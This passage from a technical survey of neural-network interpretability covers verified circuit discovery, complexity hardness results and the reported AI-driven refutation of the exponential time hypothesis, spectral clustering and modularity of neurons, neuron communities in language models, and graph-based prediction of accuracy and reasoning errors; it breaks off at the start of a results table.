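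A similar construction applies to the values that replace the removed components. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every activation those components could have on inputs in a region, not just for zero or an average. Adding a component back then keeps the circuit faithful, because the proof already covers that component's activation. This argument requires every mixture of activations from different inputs in the region to be achievable by some single input, which is a strong condition because activations in one layer normally constrain those in the next.

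The next table compares circuits found by proof with circuits found by testing samples, for four small image networks. The components are neurons in the network for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and convolutional filters in the others.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time for proved circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
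| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Circuits with the guarantee have at most about three more components on average, but finding them takes minutes instead of less than a second. Most of the sampled circuits disagree with the model on some inputs very close to those they passed on. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a circuit as evidence about safety, although the regions and tolerances are stricter than those used in most circuit research.

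The largest circuits in these experiments had about 66 filters. They came from the CIFAR-10 search that allowed for every possible replacement activation, and that search took 90 minutes on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

They also describe the smallest circuit in terms of blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. For an OR gate with both inputs on, the only minimal blocking set contains both inputs, since either one is enough to keep the output on. An AND gate has two minimal blocking sets, each containing one input. If the test is monotonic, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, which means one input for OR and two for AND.

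Finding this smallest set is also NP-hard, but existing solvers often succeed. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. Even an incomplete list gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and if the resulting set passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest circuit. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the bound, so they were the smallest possible. Researchers can therefore find the best circuit in some small trained networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

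### Whether trained networks are the worst case

These successes suggest that the hardness results may not apply to trained networks. NP-hardness only rules out a fast algorithm that works on every network, and many NP-hard problems are easy on most of the examples people need to solve. The networks in the proofs encode cliques and logical formulas, and training may never produce anything like them.

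Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about trained networks to assume they have structure that makes the search easier, so worst-case analysis is the right place to start. They accept that such structure could exist, but think the evidence counts against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or inconsistent with one another. If researchers find such structure, they will still need to describe it precisely before they can design algorithms with guarantees.

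The second part of this reply is weaker than the first, because unfaithful circuits can have causes unrelated to computational hardness, such as inaccurate gradient estimates or badly chosen vertices. Fast methods also did well on the small networks with planted circuits, though such networks may be unusually easy.

Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make the search easier, because a search is more likely to find a circuit that produces a given behaviour if the network contains many of them. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that these circuits are then competing explanations, so finding one doesn't show that it is the right one.

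The proofs mostly require a circuit to reproduce a binary output exactly, while researchers often accept a circuit that recovers 85% of a model's performance. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of such tolerance for future work, noting only that continuous outputs don't automatically make the problem easier. The results do apply to searches for individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Searching over a few hundred attention heads and MLP blocks is a different problem, but testing every combination is still impossible at that size.

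### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

The hardness results depend on two conjectures, P ≠ NP for the NP-hard problems and FPT ≠ W[1] for the W[1]-hard ones. Until October 2026, FPT ≠ W[1] had support from a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

ETH concerns 3-SAT, a form of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on n variables, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP.

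On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated algorithm that refutes ETH. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponential part of the algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). As n grows, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is impossible under ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

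The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they don't rely on ETH. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow noted the following week in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The W[1]-hardness proofs are also still valid, but there is now less reason to believe the conjecture that makes them evidence of intractability.

The lost support came from an argument about cliques. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, describe it as known that ETH rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding cliques of size k. One way to see why is to suppose that such an algorithm existed and use it to solve 3-SAT:

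1. Divide the formula's conditions into k groups.
2. Draw a vertex for every way of satisfying all the conditions in one group.
3. Join two vertices from different groups if they don't give any variable conflicting values.
4. Look for a clique of size k. It contains one solution for each group, and together these satisfy the whole formula.

With m conditions, each group involves at most about 3m/k variables, so the graph has at most about k × 2^(3m/k) vertices. If k grows slowly with the size of the formula, the total time is less than exponential in m, and a standard technique keeps m proportional to n. The clique algorithm would therefore give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Under ETH, no such algorithm exists, so if ETH is true, the clique algorithm can't exist either.

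This doesn't mean that anyone has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* lists the hardness of finding k-cliques as a separate basic hypothesis, alongside one about whether a machine that can try alternatives can stop within k steps. Either both hypotheses are true or both are false, so a fast clique algorithm would have consequences well beyond cliques.

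Still, the long failure to find such an algorithm is weaker evidence than it once seemed. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch lists two other well-known hardness conjectures that AI refuted at about the same time. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker claim that, for some c between 0 and 1, 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^(n^c) steps. This wouldn't fully restore the argument about cliques, because f(k) in a clique algorithm could grow so fast that the resulting 3-SAT algorithm would be only slightly better than exponential, which the weaker claim allows.

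Without the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), we also lose precise estimates of difficulty. ETH implied that finding the largest clique in a graph with m edges takes at least 2^(c√m) steps for some constant c. The network built from such a graph has roughly as many neurons as the graph has edges, so finding the network's smallest sufficient circuit would have needed a similar number of steps. The NP-hardness proof alone rules out polynomial time but doesn't show how much longer the search must take.

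The new algorithm probably won't speed up circuit discovery either. Fortnow explains that it offers no improvement for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating circuit discovery would probably add too many as well, since it would need variables for the network's arithmetic as well as one for each neuron.

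The algorithm is also impractical for 3-SAT itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best bound runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow expects the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in practical SAT solvers. Those solvers therefore remain the better choice for translating the search for a small circuit into SAT and solving it.

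## Clusters of neurons in the weight graph

Clustering looks for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. It starts from the graph alone, whereas a circuit search starts from a behaviour that someone has chosen. If a network divided cleanly into such groups, people could study it one group at a time. There is good evidence that many trained networks are more clustered than they would be by chance, but much less evidence that the clusters do different jobs.

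### Scoring a division

The usual score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. The degree of a vertex is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its vertices' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster X, the score for k clusters is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

A low score means that few strong edges cross between clusters. Dividing by the volume discourages trivial answers, such as splitting off a single neuron. A lone neuron has no edges inside its own cluster, so it adds a full 1 to the score, however weak its connections are.

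In the small two-neuron network, the natural clusters are {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2}. The four connections between them have a weight of 0.1 each, for a total of 0.4. The degrees of x1, h1 and y1 are 1.1, 2.2 and 1.1, so the first cluster has a volume of 4.4, as does the second. The n-cut is 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4, or about 0.18.

Filan and colleagues interpret the score in terms of probability. If you pick a cluster at random and follow one of the edges attached to its vertices, with heavier edges more likely to be chosen, the chance of leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. In the small network, this chance is 9%.

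### Spectral clustering step by step

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. The small network has only 31 ways to split its six vertices in two, but every extra vertex roughly doubles that number. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem and rounds the answer.

For two clusters, the easier problem is to give each vertex i a number uᵢ that makes this ratio as small as possible:

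Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ²

The upper sum runs over the edges, Aᵢⱼ is an edge's weight, and dᵢ is a vertex's degree. The condition Σ dᵢuᵢ = 0 rules out giving every vertex the same number. If u could take only two values, one per cluster, minimising the ratio would be the same as minimising the n-cut. Allowing any values turns it into a standard problem about eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. The full procedure for k clusters is:

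1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A.
3. Find the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues.
4. Give each vertex k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
5. Group the resulting points with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

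For the small network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has a 1 for every vertex. The next is 0.18, and its eigenvector has a 1 for x1, h1 and y1 and a −1 for the other three. With k = 2, the vertices therefore land on two points, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and k-means separates the two channels. Here the easier problem has the same answer as the hard one, but in a larger network the points spread out, and rounding can miss the best division. The result of k-means also depends on its random starting centres. Filan and colleagues normally ran it from 10 starting positions, but raised this to 100 for large image classifiers because the results were less stable.

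Computing the eigenvectors takes most of the time on a large graph. Finding all of them for N vertices takes on the order of N³ operations, or about 5 × 10¹³ for the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. Filan and colleagues used a solver that finds only the few they needed by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each multiplication takes roughly one operation per edge, and the solver performs more of them when the eigenvalues lie close together. Their pruned MLPs had only about 40,000 edges. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, and a graph of all the direct connections between them would have about 100 billion edges and take up some 400 gigabytes at four bytes per edge.

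Researchers often shrink the problem before they cluster. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several algorithms, including spectral clustering, on the neurons of Qwen2.5 models. They ran the most computationally demanding algorithms on 10,000 averages of similar neurons instead of on individual neurons. Filan and colleagues tried adding a penalty on the eigenvalues during training, and used only a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons because the penalty took so much computation. They later traced most of that computation to a coding problem, so the penalty needs less than their experience suggests.

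### Rescaling changes the clusters

N-cut depends on the sizes of the weights, so rescaling a ReLU neuron changes it even when the network's function stays the same. An example is multiplying the incoming weights of h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

| Quantity | Original | After rescaling h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight crossing between the clusters | 0.4 | 1.21 |
| Volume of {x1, h1, y1} | 4.4 | 21.41 |
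| Volume of {x2, h2, y2} | 4.4 | 5.21 |
| n-cut | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The two channels now look less separate, although every output is the same as before. The best division now puts y1 in the other cluster, which lowers the n-cut slightly, from 0.289 to 0.281, because both edges into y1 now weigh 0.1. This is the wrong channel for y1, which still gets 99% of its value from h1 on the input (1, 0).

When Filan and colleagues train networks to form clusters, they fix each neuron's scale with a convention that would solve this problem. The convention gives both versions of the small network an n-cut of 0.18. But they use it only during that kind of training. They measure ordinary MLPs without rescaling the trained weights, so those scores partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself doesn't remove the problem, because the copies contain the same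 arbitrarily scaled weights.

For convolutional networks, both Filan and colleagues and Hod and colleagues include batch normalisation in the edge weights. This cancels the size of a channel's raw incoming weights, but not the learned scale factor that batch normalisation then applies. Multiplying that factor and the accompanying shift by 10, and dividing the channel's outgoing weights by 10, still changes the graph but not the function the network computes. The correlation graphs of Hod and colleagues avoid this problem.

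### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

A low n-cut can have uninteresting causes. If training or pruning leaves most weights near zero, the network may have a division that few strong edges cross, however the remaining weights are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute from relative clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, with lower values meaning more clusterable. Relative clusterability compares the n-cut with those of a null model, networks whose weights have been randomly shuffled within each layer.

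In the small network, shuffling the four weights in each layer gives 36 distinct arrangements. Six have the original network's n-cut of 0.18 and none has a lower one, so one random arrangement in six is as clusterable as the original. Despite their equal n-cut, these six have two very different designs. Four have two parallel channels. In the other two, one hidden neuron receives both inputs through strong connections while the other drives both outputs, with only weak connections between the two halves.

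Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify images, then gradually removed 90% of the weights. They divided each network into 12 clusters and compared it with 50 shuffled copies. The next table gives the results for pruned networks trained on handwritten digits. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares.

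| Training | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 regularisation | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 regularisation | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

With standard training or dropout, the result is statistically clear but modest, and the networks are far from a set of nearly separate parts. Dividing by 12, the number of clusters, shows that 74% of the edge weight attached to a typical cluster leads out of it after standard training, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures are 70% and 77%. A random division into 12 equal clusters would give about 92%.

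Before pruning, networks trained with L1 regularisation were more clusterable than untrained networks but less clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. Their n-cut averaged 9.06, compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks and 6.50 for the shuffled copies. One likely reason the shuffled copies scored so low is that a few large weights, scattered at random, leave small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest. Filan and colleagues sometimes saw near-zero scores for this reason in trained L2 networks. They retrained those networks until the score was clearly above zero, so their L2 results leave out some of the networks they trained.

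The results for 4, 7 and 10 clusters resembled those for 12. With 2 clusters, however, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies, so the clusters are not evidence that a network has two halves.

### What makes clusters form

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input consists of two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network must identify that class. In the other, the images are unrelated, and the network must output the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could solve the second task by processing each image separately and combining the results at the end.

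| Dataset (pruned networks) | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| Digits, sum of classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Clothing, same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Clothing, sum of classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

The gap was larger for the sum tasks, as predicted, but only slightly for clothing, where the n-cut itself changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. In another test, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines scored between networks trained on either alone. The mixture should have produced the most clusterable networks if each kind of image had its own part of the network.

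In experiments with random images and random labels, training produced no relative clusterability when the dataset was too large to memorise. When the dataset had only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it, and all ten had lower n-cuts than every shuffled copy. Clusters therefore develop as a network learns, and not merely because its weights change. But random labels have no meaningful subtasks, so a network can be clusterable without its clusters matching any task a person would recognise.

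The results for convolutional networks were mixed. Small networks with three convolutional layers were never relatively clusterable after pruning, whichever regularisation Filan and colleagues used. VGG, a larger network trained on pictures of everyday objects, was relatively clusterable only with both dropout and pruning. Six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, and its copies averaged 4.185. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.906, but its copies averaged 2.938, so nearly all of its apparent clustering probably comes from its architecture, which is built from parallel branches.

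Researchers can also create clusters on purpose. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning on digits, the average n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. These clusters result partly from tags unrelated to the task, which is another reason not to infer a division of labour from a low n-cut.

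### Whether clusters do different jobs

Hod and colleagues tested the clusters' functions directly. They divided image classifiers into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models, and split each cluster by layer. They then compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, on two properties:

- A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy.
- A group is coherent if its neurons respond to related things. One test is whether a single artificial image can strongly activate the whole group. Another is whether removing the group hurts some classes much more than others.

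Clustering on weights found more highly important groups than expected, but they were a minority, and the typical group was often unimportant. In VGG networks trained on everyday objects, for example, an unusually large number of groups ranked near the top for importance, while the average group mattered less than a random one.

Whether the groups looked coherent depended on the test. In most of the networks, single images activated the clustered groups more strongly than random groups, though only by about 9 to 15% for weight-based clusters in the ImageNet model VGG-16. Removing a group rarely hurt particular classes, and on average the clustered groups were less specific to a class than random ones. This would make sense if the groups detected visual patterns that many classes share. The tests don't identify those patterns, so Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to find groups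 that deserve a closer look.

Clusters based on weights and on correlations were similar, which is surprising given how different the two graphs are. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared other methods by grouping the neurons within each layer of 249 small digit classifiers. Their "upstream" measures count two neurons as similar if they respond to inputs in similar ways, and their "downstream" measures do so if the neurons affect the output in similar ways. Measures within each family produced largely similar groupings, but there was little overlap between the groupings from the two families. Much of the downstream grouping was already present before training.

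Lange and colleagues scored their groups by modularity, Q, which is the fraction of edge weight inside clusters minus the fraction expected if edges were placed at random while each vertex kept its degree. In the small network, the two clusters contain 4 of the total edge weight of 4.4, and half the total would be expected inside them by chance, so Q = 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. Like n-cut, Q is too hard to optimise exactly on large graphs.

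They expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised modularity more than any other form of regularisation did. It did so by turning groups of neurons into near-copies of one another, so that if one was lost, the others remained. This may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs studied by Filan and colleagues more clusterable. A group of near-copies is a genuine cluster, but its neurons are backups for the same job rather than cooperating parts of a component.

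### Separate structure without separate functions

Modules may not specialise even when an engineer builds a network out of distinct ones. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two modules of 100 neurons each. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its own module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other if not. It could do this with each module recognising its own digit and sending the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

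For this design, Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)], which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: how well each module's output could identify each digit after limited retraining, which weights were needed to recognise each digit, and how strongly a module's activity depended on each digit. On two of these measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, or p fell below 0.01. On the third, it rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could therefore have almost no specialisation, even though that value suggests high modularity.

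A few connections can carry a lot of information, especially if their weights are large, and here Q counts connections but ignores their weights. At p = 0.01, about 1% of the network's connections run between modules, whereas in the pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues, around 70% of the edge weight attached to a cluster leads out of it. The comparison is rough because those MLPs have 12 clusters instead of 2, but it gives little reason to expect their clusters to work independently.

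A later version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used smaller modules and varied the number of neurons, the number of connections and the relationship between the two digits. Modules specialised more when neurons or connections were scarce. They specialised much less when both modules saw both digits, and not at all when the two digits were strongly correlated, since each digit then revealed most of the information about the other. So whether a structural module has its own function depends on the data and the network's spare capacity, neither of which appears in a weight graph. These toy networks show that the inference from structure to function can fail, but not how often it fails in larger models.

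### Clusters in language models

Weights alone can reveal a functional group in a language model, at least in one well-studied case. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every pair of components in which one can write to the residual stream and the other can read from it later. If W is the matrix with which the earlier component writes and R is the matrix with which the later one reads, the score is

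C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms makes the score independent of the components' scale, which avoids the rescaling problem. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the earlier one's output vector and the later one's input vector. The scores for GPT-2 small took 15 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card, and those for the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia took 11 minutes.

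Wang kept the 1,051 of 28,512 connections between GPT-2 small's attention heads that were unusually strong for their type and the distance between layers. An algorithm that searches for a high Q then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came next. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Fixing the 30 heads' outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets with as many heads in each layer as the community typically removed 1.9%.

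The comparison with random sets overstates the method's contribution, because the five induction heads alone account for 60.8%. The other 25 heads add about 34 percentage points, which better measures what the clustering contributed. A stricter control would combine the five induction heads with 25 random ones. Wang tested this community because its function was already known, so the functions of the other four communities are still unknown.

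Such tests are easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared a naive way of removing heads from GPT-2 small with a corrected one that acts before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. The two methods produced almost uncorrelated rankings of the heads, and their top fives had no heads in common. Wang's interventions also act before the heads are mixed, which is the correct point.

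Most other recent work clusters graphs of activity instead of weights. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs, then ablated one group from each model. In two ordinary models with a billion parameters, this did more damage than ablating random heads. Some of the evidence is weak, because the most cleanly separated group came from a test on which the model was right only 1% of the time even before ablation, and each comparison used just five random sets. The failure in a mixture-of-experts model is more informative. Xu found a group there that matched known types of head significantly better than random groupings of the data would, but ablating it improved the model's predictions, so the model didn't depend on these heads even though they were active together.

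Communities may also not match the categories people care about. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked parts of Llama models to skills such as memory and language by pruning the models and testing them on many datasets. The communities they found didn't match standard categories of cognitive function. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a skill changed the weights more than fine-tuning random parts did, but wasn't clearly more accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

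The largest search so far uses no predefined categories. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they selected the five MLP neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated influence on the next token. They joined two neurons with an edge if both were selected on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched the graph for communities.

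One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Ablating the six changed the predictions considerably, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Shilov and colleagues then kept these six and four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053, and few clusters in any network have passed such a demanding test.

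The neurons in this community are partly interchangeable. In the stripped-down layers, removing any one of the six had almost no effect, even though the strongest neuron alone could produce most of the group's effect. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the whole group, just as it misses both inputs to an OR gate. Other communities are organised differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

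Communities of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This standard is lenient, because a community only had to be necessary and sufficient for the contribution of one layer. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that met it for 12 or more layers. The method analyzes only the last token, so it can't find groups that work across several positions. Like n-cut clustering, each run of the algorithm assigns a neuron to exactly one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. No single run explained more than 5.7% of the prompts. The 10.3% comes from pooling six runs at different levels of detail, which allows communities to overlap.

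## Predicting accuracy and errors from graph measurements

Network science, which studies graphs such as friendship networks and food webs, has many ways to measure a graph's structure besides finding clusters. Researchers have used these measurements to predict how accurate a neural network will be and, more recently, whether a language model has just made a mistake.

Four measurements come up often:

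- The degree of a vertex is here the number of edges attached to it, whatever their weights.
- The density of a directed graph is the fraction of possible edges that exist, |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)).
- The betweenness of a vertex is the number of shortest paths between other vertices that pass through it. If several equally short paths join the same two vertices, each counts as a fraction.
- A motif is a small pattern of connections that recurs in a graph, usually more often than in randomised copies. One example is the diamond, in which one vertex feeds two others and both of these feed a fourth.

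The next table gives these measurements for the small two-neuron network, before and after deleting its four weak crossing edges.

| Measurement | All eight edges | Four straight edges |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of h1 | 4 | 2 |
| Density | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Betweenness of h1 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of diamonds | 4 | 0 |

The values in the first column would be the same for an untrained copy, because they depend only on which connections exist. To measure the effects of training, a researcher has to use the weights or activations, often by deleting edges below a threshold. The choice of threshold then affects every result.

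Some researchers choose a graph, build a network with that wiring and see how well it learns. Others train an ordinary network and measure a graph extracted from it. Only the extracted graphs can reveal learned structure, because the chosen graphs are fixed before training.

### Graphs chosen before training

In *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, Janik and Nowak (2020) trained 1,020 image classifiers, each wired according to a different graph of 30 or 60 vertices. Each vertex was a small block containing a convolution and a ReLU, and all the networks had about the same number of weights. Janik and Nowak then compared 54 measurements of the graphs with the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

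No single measurement was enough to identify the best networks. The worst were easier to recognise because their graphs were usually sparse and contained long chains of operations. The differences in accuracy were small, though. A network counted as one of the best if it got at least 93.25% of the images right, and as one of the worst if it got less than 92%.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, could identify a group of good graphs from all the measurements together. This suggests that the graph's shape matters, but the forest was too complicated to show how. Janik and Nowak therefore devised a simpler rule: the graph should look elongated when drawn in two dimensions and have no edge whose removal would split it in two. Of the top 50 networks, 68% satisfied the rule, compared with 17% of the other 970 and none of the bottom 50.

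This is less useful for choosing a network than it sounds. Only 34 of the about 199 graphs that satisfied the rule were in the top 50, so following the rule raises the chance of getting a top-50 network from 5% to 17%. Janik and Nowak also chose the cut-off for "elongated" using these same results, so the rule might do worse on new graphs.

Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, tested modularity by wiring every hidden layer of an MLP according to the same graph of 128 vertices, divided into up to eight communities. With five layers, these networks generally did better than a fully connected one, which got 33.28% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. But they made fewer errors as more of their edges ran between communities. If a fraction μ of each vertex's edges leave its community, and there are c communities of equal size, the modularity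 is

Q ≈ (1 − μ) − 1/c

With four communities, Q falls to zero at μ = 0.75. The best results came near or beyond the point where Q reaches zero, so the best networks with communities were barely modular. Most of the benefit may come from having fewer connections. Among graphs with a few very high-degree vertices, the best network without communities improved on the fully connected one by 3%, and the best with communities improved on it by 3.3%.

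All the eight-layer networks with communities did worse than the baseline. However, Arya and Lee give the same baseline error, 33.28%, for eight layers as for five, so the comparison may mix the effects of communities and depth.

Motif counts gave much better predictions in a smaller setting. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose neurons feed back into one another over three time steps. They trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, then trained another network to predict what fraction of the functions each wiring could learn. The number of connections alone gave poor predictions, but counts of the 16 possible patterns of connections among three neurons gave almost perfect ones. Most of this accuracy could be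 achieved with just three numbers: the number of connections, the number of pairs of neurons that feed each other, and the number of three-neuron loops.

Adding three-node loops to larger, sparse networks also improved them. Networks without these loops did badly even when signals could spread just as widely, so the loops seem to help for some reason other than spreading information. This finding doesn't apply directly to the image classifiers and transformers in earlier sections, because their graphs contain no loops.

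### Motifs and correlations in trained networks

In an early study of extracted graphs, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs in MLPs with just 65 neurons. They trained the networks on two artificial datasets, using three methods of setting the initial weights. They then sorted the trained weights by sign and size, treated those near zero as absent, and gave each pattern of four or six neurons a score:

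Z = (N − average in randomised copies) / standard deviation in randomised copies

Here N is the number of times the pattern occurs in the real network. If it occurs 50 times there and an average of 30 times in the randomised copies, with a standard deviation of 5, then Z = 4.

The same two four-neuron patterns, one of them the diamond, stood out with all three methods of setting the initial weights. But with two of the methods, these patterns were already the most significant before training. Zambra and colleagues suspected that the layered architecture itself makes them more common. The small network supports this, because it has four diamonds whatever its weights are. The study therefore shows that trained networks contain motifs, but not that learning produced them.

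Motif counts are also hard to obtain for large models. The 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small form about 8 trillion sets of three, and far more sets of four.

Graphs based on activity show a clearer effect of training. For example, *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) joins two neurons with an edge if their activations are strongly correlated. The graph had little organisation at first, spread widely within about 100 training steps, and shrank to a smaller, more compact network by the end. The pattern was similar for correlation thresholds from 0.5 upwards. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) reports that structural measurements of trained image networks correlate with performance, but more weakly than measurements of the networks' dynamics do.

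### Checking a model's reasoning from its attribution graphs

All these studies describe a network as a whole. Attribution graphs allow a narrower question, which is whether the graph of one computation shows that the computation went wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which they first published in October 2025. It works as follows:

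1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solves a problem in written steps.
2. For each step, the program builds an attribution graph at the step's last token, using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. It then prunes the graph, for example to the parts that account for 80% of the influence on the output.
3. It reduces the graph to a fixed list of measurements.
4. A classifier estimates from these measurements whether the step is wrong. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

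The problems were Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The classifier needed examples of right and wrong steps, so Zhao and colleagues had a larger language model label each step. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they kept only the labels that a separate automatic check confirmed. They discarded all steps after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses an earlier wrong result should count as right.

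They compared CRV with ten other methods based on the model's output probabilities or internal activations. The AUROC in the next table is the AUC from the section on circuit searches, multiplied by 100. It is the percent chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct step, so random guessing scores 50.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, CRV |
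|---|---|---|---|
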